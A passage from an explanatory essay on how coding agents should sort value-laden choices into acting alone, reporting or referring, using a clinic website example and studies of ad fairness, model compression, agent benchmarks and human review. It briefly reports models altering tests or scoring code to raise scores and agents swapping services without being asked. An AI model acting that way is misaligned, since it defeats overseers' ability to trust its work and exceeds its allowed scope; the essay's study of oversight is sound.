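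The same ad reached an audience that was over 55% men when its budget was very low and under 45% men when its budget was high. The likely reason is that advertisers compete harder to reach women, so a low-budget ad loses more of those auctions. A small firm could therefore advertise a job mostly to men just by spending little.

The researchers warned that their results describe only their own ads, not how job ads are delivered in general. More men than women may also click on ads for lumber jobs. But a woman who would have applied can't click on an ad she never sees, and maximising clicks doesn't account for her loss.

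### What the settlement changed

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over housing ads, and they settled within days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time. It also stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build a system that would make the audience for a housing ad resemble the people eligible to see it.

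The settlement measures the gap between an ad's eligible audience and its actual showings, which it calls variance, by adding up the differences in each group's share and halving the total. If men and women each make up 50% of the eligible audience, but men receive 40% of the showings and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* set targets for the end of 2023, when variance had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race. Court oversight was to last until 27 June 2026.

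Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the new system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with the system switched on for one ad in each pair. It worked by the settlement's measure, as variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it in all 18 tests for race. But with the system on, the ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, the audience became more equal, but both of the groups compared saw the ad less.

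The choice of metric made some of this possible. The settlement's metric counts showings and gives every ad equal weight, whatever its size. An ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times therefore has a variance of zero. Using data on political ads, Imana and colleagues calculated that 78.9% of all showings could go uncorrected if Meta left out the largest 19% of ads, as the target for race would allow. They didn't find that Meta had done this.

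They also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups. This reached more people in every group than Meta's system did and cost advertisers less, so the losses under Meta's system weren't necessary for fairness. Before accepting a trade-off between speed and equal treatment, a reviewer should ask whether anyone has looked for a better design.

Meta had said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the system to US job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require. When Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad labelled as a housing ad, its audience was 43 to 44% Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit ad, the audience was 55 to 60% Black, close to the 60 to 65% it had with no correction.

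In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Facebook had reinforced stereotypes by showing job ads for "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm, as Dotto reported for CNN. In October 2025 France's rights watchdog called the system indirect sex discrimination. Meta rejected the French ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

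A coding agent that tunes a recommendation or reminder system could easily do the same thing on a small scale. Suppose the clinic asks the agent to get more bookings per paid text message. The agent might stop texting patients who rarely reply, and some of them may rarely reply because they don't read English well.

### Smaller AI models

Agents also make software cheaper to run by shrinking the AI models inside it. *Pruning* removes the connections that seem to contribute least to a model's answers. The smaller model can take up less memory and, on suitable hardware, run faster. *Quantisation* stores the model's numbers less precisely. Using 4 bits for each number instead of 16, for example, cuts the memory they need to about a quarter but makes most of the numbers slightly wrong.

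The usual check on a pruned model is whether its average accuracy stays about the same, but this can miss a serious problem. In 2019 and 2020, Sara Hooker and colleagues heavily pruned image classifiers and found that overall accuracy barely changed, while the new errors were concentrated in a small share of the pictures. In classifiers trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, pruning did the most harm to groups that were rare in the training data. Reducing a model's capacity seems to lower its accuracy on unusual cases first.

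Those models were small and only classified images. With language models, the comparable worry is about languages with little training data. In 2024 Kelly Marchisio and colleagues found that quantisation hurt languages with non-Latin scripts most, and that automatic tests greatly underestimated the damage. In Japanese, automatic scores fell by 1.7% on average, but human judges reported a 16% drop.

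More recent measurements suggest that the damage depends heavily on how much a model is compressed. Benjamin Marie and Atsushi Fujita (2025) tested five language models on translation in 55 languages. Compressing to 4 bits often preserved quality for large models and widely used languages, but translation got significantly worse for languages with less data, especially at 2 bits. Anmol Mekala and colleagues (2025) found that, on tasks with very long texts, 8-bit versions lost about 0.8% of their accuracy on average, while some 4-bit versions lost up to 59%. The losses tended to be worse when the text wasn't in English.

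Compressing a language model doesn't always widen the gaps between groups of people. Federico Marcuzzi and colleagues (2025) measured how quantisation, a form of compression, affected stereotypes, fairness, toxicity and sentiment in language models. Quantisation had no significant effect on sentiment and sometimes reduced toxicity, but strong compression slightly increased stereotyping and unfair treatment. These effects were broadly similar across demographic categories.

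So an agent shouldn't assume that a compressed model is unfair, or that it is harmless because its average performance didn't drop. If the clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages by urgency, the agent should compare the original and compressed versions in every language the patients write in. It should also count missed emergencies and false alarms separately, as with the login lock.

### Performance changes that pass

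A faster algorithm passes the working test if it gives the same results, makes nobody's page slower and doesn't use up something else people care about, such as memory or battery life. Converting each date once before sorting the visits probably passes. Removing code that no browser ever runs probably does too, since every patient then has less to download. Both changes still have to avoid the timing leaks that can affect login forms.

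The change that left patients waiting 0.5 or 11.5 seconds fails, but the agent may be able to fix it by having the page fetch data in advance only on good connections. The two groups then wait 0.5 and 11.0 seconds. The mean is 1.55 seconds, which is lower than both the original mean and the mean for the version that slowed some patients down. This works only if the page can reliably detect which connections are good, and the agent has to test that too.

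To know that a change leaves no users worse off, the agent has to compare loading times separately for each kind of device, browser and connection, and count failed visits as well as slow ones. If 2% of visits come from old tablets, a random sample of 500 visits will include only about ten from those tablets, which is too few to reveal a modest slowdown. The agent should therefore test extra visits from small groups like this one.

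Checking whether older patients wait longer is harder, because the clinic would have to link loading times to ages, which would create another log of personal data. A developer can avoid this by testing the page on an old tablet with a slowed connection and made-up patient data. The agent can run much of that test on simulated devices, but someone at the clinic has to tell it which devices the patients own.

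## How to sort decisions into act alone, report and refer

Most of the agent's choices at the clinic failed the neutrality test, but a person doesn't have to make all of them. Engineers have always made value-laden choices without asking anyone, often because a law or standard already determined the answer. An agent can sometimes rely on the same laws and standards. When it can't, it has to make the choice without comment (act alone), make it and list it for review (report), or stop and ask a person (refer).

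### When somebody has already decided

In *Deciding on Ethical Issues in Engineering Design*, Van Gorp and Van de Poel compare four design projects. Van Gorp studied them by observing design teams, reading their documents and interviewing engineers. Two were *normal design*, in which the product's way of working, shape and materials are all familiar. The other two were *radical design*, in which at least one of these is new.

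In the normal projects, the engineers settled most ethical questions by following a regulative framework, which consists of the laws, technical standards and certification rules for a kind of product, and the accepted interpretations of them. One team designed pipes and pressure vessels for chemical plants under a European directive, and appointed bodies check such designs. The other designed an arched bridge over a canal in Amsterdam and followed the Dutch building decree in calculating its strength. Legislators and standards committees had already made the value judgement about how much risk of a collapse is acceptable.

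The radical teams relied mostly on norms of their own. One team was designing a family car that weighed at most 400 kilograms, a third of the usual weight. It rejected the standard European crash tests because they favoured heavy cars and the people inside them. One of its norms was that drivers should feel a little vulnerable, because team members had noticed that they took more risks in modern cars than in an old Citroën. The other team was designing a light trailer from composite materials and took "safe" to mean that the trailer wouldn't break. More than half of its engineers had master's degrees in aerospace engineering, but nobody at the company had worked on traffic safety, and the team neglected the cyclists and pedestrians whom a truck might hit.

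An appointments page is mostly normal design. If a security standard that binds the clinic fixes how slow the password check must be, the agent can apply it without asking anyone to weigh patients' waiting time against the risk of a break-in. Van Gorp and Van de Poel argue that frameworks of such standards justify the public's trust in engineers because they come from recognised, legitimate procedures. That justification should extend to an agent that applies the standard correctly.

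The four projects also show how this can go wrong:

- **Gaps.** The rules for pressure vessels required a risk analysis but didn't say which accidents to plan for. The engineers used company standards or asked the customer or the certifying body. An agent that finds a gap should look for a policy or ask too.
- **Somebody else's job.** The bridge designers left the detailed rules on builders' working conditions to the contractor, although their design affected the builders' risks. An agent told to make a page faster could likewise treat privacy law as outside its task.
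- **Outdated assumptions.** The trailer rules assumed metal. They referred to "the stress in the material", which means nothing for a composite whose parts carry different stresses.
- **Doubtful authority.** 4TU.Ethics' *Ethical issues in engineering design*, a summary of Van Gorp's doctoral research, adds that parts of the frameworks were inconsistent or ambiguous, and that it was unclear whether everyone affected accepted them.

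Four projects are a small sample, and none was a software project. No inspector certifies a clinic's timeout, and the logging tool's 90-day default isn't a regulative framework, because nobody with authority over patients' data chose it.

### Five questions, in order

**1. Does a framework or written policy settle it?** If so, the agent should follow the rule and name it in its report, so a reviewer can check that the rule fits the case. The clinic's policies lack the authority of law, but they record decisions by people responsible for the clinic. The danger is that the agent stops thinking once it finds a rule. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that someone carries out without questioning them. They want agents to notice when a request breaks no rule but is ambiguous enough in its context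 to need a person's attention.

**2. Does the decision pass the neutrality test?** If it does, only the risk of a mistake remains. If the agent reports a pass, it should say which list it used. A decision that fails doesn't always need to be referred to a person. For example, the choice between showing ten visits and showing twenty fails the test, but so little is at stake that the agent can pick one and report it.

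**3. Can someone undo it, including for the people already affected?** *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have saved the complete earlier state, whoever is acting must be able to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. Most privacy mistakes fail the third condition. Even if the clinic deletes Anna's page from the cache, Ben has already seen her prescriptions.

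Undoing an action can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file after a colleague had edited it, the colleague's work disappeared every time. In another test, removing a database table that the agent had created also deleted a row that somebody had added since, although the database then looked just as it had at the start. Even experts can misjudge what is reversible. When Sufi reviewed the pair's draft labels for 148 tools with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 put the tool in a less reversible class.

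A change is easiest to undo before release, when a developer can throw the code away. After release, a wrong dose may already have harmed someone.

**4. Would an error show in time?** If the agent makes a heading the wrong colour, someone will probably notice within a day. But if a patient's browser can no longer open the page, that patient's visits are missing from the speed statistics, and passwords written to a log can go unnoticed for months. When an error wouldn't show, the agent should add a check that reveals it, such as a count of failed visits. Somebody else should choose some of the test cases, because the agent may repeat its own misunderstanding in the check, as it did when it tested the sorting routine on three visits from one month.

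**5. Who is affected, and did they agree to the delegation?** A developer who lets an agent name variables has to work with those names, but the clinic's patients never chose the agent and probably don't know it exists. In *Ethics, Technology Assessment and Industry*, Van de Poel calls it ethically desirable to involve the people affected by engineering decisions or to ask for their informed consent. The clinic can't consult every patient about every timeout, but it can include patients when it writes its policies. It should also give them a way to object afterwards. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends a complaints route for people who didn't delegate anything, so that a customer can get a record corrected without access to an employee's agent. Agreement can also be meaningless, for instance if it consists of a clause that nobody reads.

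The answers lead to a treatment as follows:

- **Refer** if the agent is about to do something harmful that nobody can undo. Also refer if no rule settles the choice, it fails the neutrality test, and people outside the team could lose more than a trivial amount.
- **Report** if the agent had to interpret a rule, if the choice is neutral but a mistake could hurt someone, or if it isn't neutral but little is at stake. Somebody must read the report before the code reaches users.
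- **Act alone** if the choice is neutral and any mistake would be harmless or easy to notice and reverse.

The clinic should give the agent these rules in writing. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) had ten models judge pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one feature. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models. But when a written policy determined the right answer, the three models tested on this scored at least 97%.

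### When a question is worth asking

That leaves the choices whose cost falls on the developer who gave the instruction. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has misunderstood what the developer wants, and that the misunderstanding would waste five hours. The expected loss is 0.02 × 300 minutes = 6 minutes. If the developer needs three minutes to deal with a question, the agent should ask. In general, with p for the probability of a wrong choice, L for the loss it causes and c for the cost of the interruption, the agent should ask when

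p × L > c

Here, asking pays whenever p is above 3/300, or 1%.

The idea is older than coding agents. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied it in 1999 to LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and guessed whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could act, ask or do nothing. A coding agent has the same three options when it finds a page on the clinic's website that seems to be unused. Say that deleting a page the developer wanted would cost 300 minutes, and keeping an unwanted one would cost 30 minutes of upkeep. If q is the probability that the developer wants it gone, the expected costs in minutes are:

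- deleting it: (1 − q) × 300
- keeping it: q × 30
- asking: 3

The agent should keep the page if q is below 10%, delete it if q is above 99%, and ask in between.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes explicit that a question is worth only as much as its answer improves the decision. In the first example, if the answer had only an even chance of preventing the mistake, the question would save three minutes of expected loss instead of six, only just enough to make up for the time spent asking.

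Reporting can take less time than asking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking first with acting and being corrected afterwards. Suppose the developer takes half a minute to read a line in the agent's report, and an error caught then takes 30 minutes to repair instead of 300. If the developer catches every error, reporting takes 0.5 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.1 minutes on average, compared with three for a question. If the developer misses half of them, the average repair takes 165 minutes and reporting takes 0.5 + 0.02 × 165 = 3.8 minutes. With these numbers, reporting takes less time than asking only if the developer misses fewer than about a third of the errors.

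How disruptive a question is also depends on what else is waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model one person who oversees several agents, so that each question can delay the others. They prove that no policy that treats each task separately is always optimal. Agents in the model can search for an answer themselves, keep working while a question waits, and withdraw the question if they find the answer first. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. If there is a 50% chance that the clinic has written down its retention policy, and each search would find an existing policy half the time, the first search has a 25% chance of success. That chance falls to 17% after one failure and 10% after two.

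### Where the calculation fails

The rule fails when the harm falls on people other than the user. Dong and colleagues measure success by how well an action fits the user's intent, so their measure leaves out any loss that the user doesn't care about. If a longer log could expose patients' medical records but the developer loses nothing by it, L is zero and the agent never asks. The agent could add the patients' losses to L, but weighing a developer's time against an exposed medical record is the value judgement it was supposed to refer.

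It also fails when nobody can undo the harm. A developer who occasionally loses five hours gets the time back over many tasks because the agent saves so many interruptions, but nothing can make up for a patient's death from a wrong dose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses this with a rule that an agent should escalate if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds its budget. The agent should therefore escalate an irreversible action even when it is highly confident of success.

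Relying on confidence is risky because p is often the agent's own estimate. The agent that installed the broken sorting routine would have put the chance of a mistake near zero. Basing p on how often reviewers corrected similar choices would be safer.

### The seven choices at the clinic

| Choice | Treatment | Main reason | Fact that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a function in two | Act alone | No patient could notice, and programmers can reverse it | The function handles passwords: report it, with a test that the password is still erased |
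| Replace the sorting routine | Report | Neutral if correct, but a mistake could kill someone and look normal | The agent can release code without review: refer |
| Cache finished pages | Refer | A wrong key discloses records for good, and an old copy can show an old dose | The cache holds only public files, such as the logo: act alone |
| Log each request with the account | Refer | It creates a record of patients' visits that they didn't agree to | The log contains nothing that identifies a patient: report |
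| Keep the logs for 90 days | Refer | No period is best for every interest | A written policy sets the period: follow it and report |
| Drop old browsers | Refer | Some patients lose the page, and nobody sees them leave | Old browsers still get the extra code they need: report |
| Give up after two seconds | Refer | It cuts off patients with weak signals | Tests show that a longer limit cuts off no working connection: report |

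Five referrals seem a lot for a one-line instruction, but the agent can avoid three by choosing a different design. It can cache only the public files, keep supporting old browsers and leave the timeout unchanged. The page will still be faster, because the new sorting routine can convert each date just once.

The agent can ask about both logging choices at once: "May I record which account opens each page, and delete the records after two weeks? All developers could read them. Without account names, I could still find most slow pages, but not faults that affect a single patient." From this, the developer can see what each side stands to lose, which would not be clear from "May I turn on logging?" The developer may have to pass the question to whoever is responsible for patients' data, and the agent can work on the sorting routine meanwhile.

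### Objections

A clinic that follows this procedure could still get too many questions, and its developers might approve them without reading, as people do with cookie banners. Sorting by reversibility doesn't solve this on its own. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs of an older model through their system, which asks before actions that are hard to undo. The system would have paused 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that asks before every change.

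Limiting the number of questions works better. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models customer-service tasks with simulated users. Allowing only one to three questions per task reduced the demand on users' attention by 36 to 73%, while the agents kept 86 to 94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. The researchers considered a question valuable only if the agent needed the answer, couldn't find it in the conversation or look it up, and could get it from the user. But the score measured success at the user's task, not what outsiders lost from an unasked question. Zhang and colleagues exempted questions that a policy required, such as identity checks. The clinic should do the same for questions about patients' interests and irreversible steps.

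The clinic can also approve rules instead of individual actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) calls the set of actions that such rules authorise a delegation envelope. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. The more severe an action's effects, the more certain the agent must be that the rules allow it. Once the clinic has answered the logging question, it can record the answer as a rule so that no agent needs to ask again.

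A second objection is that small risks add up. If an agent makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, each choice would need a risk below about 1 in 19,500. Choices are often not independent, because an agent that misunderstands date formats may make the same mistake in every project it works on. Somebody should therefore set a limit for the total risk and check a random sample of the choices that agents make alone.

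The rule for asking has the same flaw. Suppose an agent makes 100 similar choices, each with a 0.9% chance of wasting five hours. The expected loss from each is 2.7 minutes, so an agent that judges each choice separately never asks a three-minute question, although together the choices waste 270 minutes on average. If one question could settle all of them, asking it would save far more time than it takes.

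People miss values too. The trailer engineers were highly educated and still neglected cyclists. A tired developer asked about old browsers may think only of colleagues with new laptops. So referring a decision doesn't guarantee a better answer. If the person knows no more about the patients than the agent does, the referral may add only authority. That authority still matters, because the clinic can hold the person to account and the patients have someone to complain to. But the agent should send the question to someone who knows the people affected, and should name those people in it.

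### Published scales of autonomy

Researchers have ranked degrees of automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance, and adopts a newer scale for AI agents. That scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define five levels by the user's role:

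| Level | User's role | What the clinic's developer would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work and ask the agent for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | Share the planning and the work, and take over any part at will |
| 3 | Consultant | Let the agent lead, and supply knowledge and preferences when it asks |
| 4 | Approver | Step in only when the agent is stuck or needs a consequential action approved |
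| 5 | Observer | Watch, with an off-switch as the only control |

The names of these levels can be misleading. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares them with an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues, in which the AI is the consultant and gives advice only when a person asks for it.

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability, so developers can require even a highly capable agent to consult its user. But the clinic's task needs different levels of autonomy for different decisions. The developer can be an observer for the split function and should be a consultant for the logs. The approver role is worse for a value-laden choice, because an approver asked "Keep logs for 90 days?" can easily just say yes, whereas a consultant has to say what matters. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the open problems of level 4, the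 approver level.

Permission settings are more precise than a single level, but they usually distinguish only between kinds of action. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* explains that its coding agent, Claude Code, can read files by default but must ask before changing anything, and that users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks. A permission to edit code would cover both the split function and the cache that shows Anna's prescriptions to Ben.

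*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) comes closer to the three treatments. Its coding agent takes some actions silently, records others for later inspection, and stops to ask about the rest. It learns which actions to treat in which way from the developer's past decisions, so a run of approvals makes it ask less often about similar changes. That suits choices where any harm falls on the developer. Mishandled patient data harms patients, and a developer who approved everything because the harm fell on someone else would train the agent to stop asking. Hedwig also enforces hard constraints regardless of what it has learned, and the clinic's rules on caching, logging and retention should be among them.

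## Whether agents and reviewers respect the limits

The clinic's rules on caching, logging and retention protect patients only if the agent follows them, or if a person notices when it doesn't. Experiments and surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that agents handle many unspecified choices badly, and that reviewers often miss the resulting problems while feeling confident in their reviews.

### Whether agents ask

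Agents can ask good questions when told to. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and could question another AI model, which played the client and knew the full requirements. One copy of the agent then wrote the software without further help. A second copy answered questions about what the client wanted, so that these questions couldn't give the first copy any hints.

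The best of the nine models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5% on the questions, and its software passed every acceptance test in 67 of the 100 tasks. The weakest model's software did so in 39. Models that understood the client better also tended to deliver better software.

But Li and colleagues had told every agent to clarify the critical details, so the scores don't show whether an agent would ask unprompted. *ClarEval* (2026), a similar test, also tells its agents to ask about anything ambiguous. Some of its tasks leave out the goal, so nobody could write the right code without asking. The clinic's agent, by contrast, could finish the page without asking how long to keep the logs, because the logging tool supplied an answer.

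There is less evidence about what agents do when nobody tells them to ask. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues gave programmers open-ended tasks and observed that Claude Code asked questions only sporadically.

### What agents choose by default

An agent that doesn't ask still has to pick something. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) reviews research that found models tend to pick popular libraries (packages of ready-made code) over less popular ones that do the same job. Models can also favour particular cloud providers, which rent out computers for storing and processing data. In some cases, models replaced a service in existing code with another without being asked.

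Preferring popular libraries is often sensible, since more people are looking for their faults. Replacing a cloud provider is a bigger step, because it could send the clinic's patient records to a company the clinic has no contract with, and the page would look the same afterwards.

Researchers have measured the security of agents' choices more thoroughly. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the vulnerable code from each project, and asked six agents to write it again. The task had three versions, in which the missing code was a single function, a whole file, or a large part of the project. The instructions described what the software should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a real attack succeeded against it.

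Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the results worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, produced code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 25.1% of tasks. Agents that took more steps didn't write safer code.

The researchers built every task around a spot where a real project had gone wrong, and they preferred the harder cases, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. Newer models may also do better. But in two earlier benchmarks with different tasks, agents also usually failed to write code that was both correct and secure. In *SecureVibeBench* (2025), the best agent solved 23.8% of 105 tasks both correctly and securely, and *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked.

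Many of these failures are plain mistakes. For example, a program that unpacks uploaded zip files may handle ordinary ones correctly but let a specially made one overwrite files elsewhere on the server. Nobody at the clinic would want that, so better agents should make this mistake less often. The benchmark also includes weaknesses that depend on a policy nobody has stated, and the agents almost never avoided those. More skill won't help as much with them. If the clinic hasn't decided whether receptionists may see prescriptions, even an excellent programmer can't work out the right access rule from the code.

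### Rules in configuration files

Developers usually tell a coding agent about such a policy in a configuration file, a project file that the agent's software loads before or during a task. For *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 of these files from 8,893 public projects in August 2026. They used two AI models to find statements that matched any of Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked samples of the results by hand.

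Statements whose content matched a principle appeared in 39.4% of the files. A statement counted even if the developer was only thinking of good engineering.

| Principle | Share of files |
|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% |
| Transparency | 16.0% |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% |
| Reliability and safety | 14.4% |
| Fairness | 5.6% |
| Ways to contest a decision | 1.2% |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% |
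| Wellbeing of people and the environment | 0.6% |

Some of the rules would have helped the clinic. One file includes the rule "Authentication alone does not prove ownership". The clinic's agent missed this point when its cache showed Anna's prescriptions to Ben, who had logged in correctly.

Most rules protect the people who build the software. Gao and colleagues read 702 samples closely and found that 57% mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, while only 20% mentioned end users or society. The privacy rules mainly concern developers' secrets, such as passwords and the keys that give programs access to other services. An agent could obey such a rule and still record which patient opened which page. The fairness rules covered translation and accessibility, and none of the 93 files examined for fairness dealt with discrimination. Some rules may protect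 people they don't name, and public projects may differ from a clinic's private code. Even so, a clinic that copied a typical file would probably have to add rules to protect its patients.

Gao and colleagues didn't test whether agents follow these rules. Nearly all the rules are ordinary sentences. An agent can overlook them, and text it reads later can override them. Developers can enforce some of them with permission settings or with hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at set moments and can block an action. But settings, hooks and connections to outside tools made up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related content. The clinic could write "never put passwords in logs" in the configuration file and also have a script run the invented-password test on every change.

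A small experiment suggests that written rules affect what agents produce, though not always for the better. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that agents built web applications in two frameworks, with or without written security requirements. With the requirements, 83% and 84% of the working applications resisted every attack, compared with 70% and 75% without. But the number that both worked and resisted every attack fell from 16 to 15 with one framework and from 18 to 16 with the other. The percentages imply that fewer applications worked, about 18 instead of 23 with the first framework and 19 instead of 24 with the second. With so few applications, chance could explain the differences, but a clinic that adds a security rule should still check that its patients can log in.

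### Rules that AI companies write

Companies also write general rules for their models that apply even if a project has no configuration file. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to avoid losing time waiting for a person where it reasonably can, for instance by asking a question and continuing with other work, or by making its choices clear and reversible. Anthropic thinks a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

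OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, under which a model should weigh the harm a wrong assumption could do against the burden of asking a question, and state its assumptions if it goes ahead. In September 2025 OpenAI added that agents should stay within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user and limit side effects, especially those that are hard to undo.

The two companies largely agree, although Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement and OpenAI more on an agreed scope. Both approaches work well when an agent is about to delete the clinic's records. They work less well for the 90-day log, because the instruction was clear and leaving a default in place doesn't look destructive. Both companies also want their models to avoid harming other people, but the agent would first have to notice that the log could harm someone.

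### What people check

If the agent doesn't notice, a person might. Wu and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents how often they approved seven kinds of action, such as reading files that contain secrets or running destructive commands, without close review. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way. Among the others, the share was 67%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. So a developer who reads every changed line may still approve, without close review, a command that deletes a folder.

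Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other developers did.

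These habits are self-reported, and a quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar and harmless. The researchers also didn't ask which actions developers had approved in advance through their settings. It may be more worrying that only 20% kept or checked a record of what their agents had done, because without a record nobody can catch a careless approval later. Developers who inspected the list of changed lines approved several of the riskier kinds of action less often. The researchers suggest that people look more closely when they have something concrete to look at.

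Companies are also asking people to approve fewer agent actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, stops for a person roughly 200 times less often with automated approval than with manual approval.

Reviewing the code itself is hard too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

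A developer who says "I'm sure it's fine" therefore tells the clinic little. Time spent was a better sign. People averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. They also did better in the second half of the session, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. The clinic could similarly show its reviewers what they missed last month.

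The result also affects the choice between reporting and asking. In the earlier example, a report took less of the developer's time than a three-minute question only if the developer missed fewer than about a third of the errors. These participants missed 61%. At that rate, the expected time for a report rises to 0.5 + 0.02 × (0.39 × 30 + 0.61 × 300) = 4.4 minutes. A good report should do better than this because it names the choice, whereas the participants had to find the defect themselves. But an agent that hands over 400 changed lines as its report gives the reviewer much the same task as the participants had.

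Passing tests can make reviewers less careful. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, mostly from one large technology company, and found that some treated test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Serious problems may be especially easy to miss. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 ways agents depart from what people expect, and the users thought the most severe ones were also the hardest to notice.

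### Ethical fading

Sometimes reviewers notice a choice but miss its moral side. The psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick called this *ethical fading* in 2004. For example, a manager who calls a decision "a business matter" may stop thinking about the people it hurts.

Cheong and colleagues, who reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, think the same could happen when an agent picks a default and the developer sees only code. With the clinic's log, for example, the list of changes shows a line that turns on logging, which looks like a debugging question, but the 90-day default doesn't appear anywhere. The developer approves the line, and neither the developer nor the agent has considered whether patients would want the clinic to keep a record of their visits to the page.

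Cheong and colleagues make five recommendations:

1. List the kinds of choice an agent must refer to a person, and have it name every choice the task didn't specify when it submits its work.
2. Keep each change small enough for one reviewer to read, and add a second reviewer if it involves a listed choice.
3. Back up written instructions with automatic checks where possible.
4. Look for changes to tests, and put a named person in charge of the test files.
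5. Record which agent and configuration produced each change, and who approved it.

They say nobody has tested these recommendations with software teams. The papers they draw on are about other uses of AI, such as negotiation and companionship, so the arguments may not carry over to programming.

The experiment with hidden defects casts some doubt on the second recommendation, because participants reviewed only one function at a time and still missed most of the defects. Small changes are probably necessary for good review, but they aren't enough. The fourth recommendation has better support. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that leading models had altered tests or scoring code to raise their scores. An agent that can rewrite a test may therefore pass it without having done the task correctly.

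The fifth recommendation is partly about language. "The agent decided to keep the logs" doesn't identify anyone the patients could complain to, even though it sounds like an explanation.

### Recording decisions before the code exists

Under the first recommendation, the agent lists its choices at the end of a task, when changing them takes more work. Aporia, an experimental tool by Kasibatla and colleagues, raises choices at the start. The programmer types a goal, and the tool suggests yes-or-no questions, five at a time, with arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. Each answer goes into a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit. The tool turns each decision into tests, and an agent then writes the software and runs the tests.

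At the clinic, one question might be "Should the server delete log entries after 14 days?" If the developer says yes, a test could create an entry dated 15 days ago, run the clean-up routine and check that the entry is gone. People can then read the recorded decision, and the test fails if a later change undoes it.

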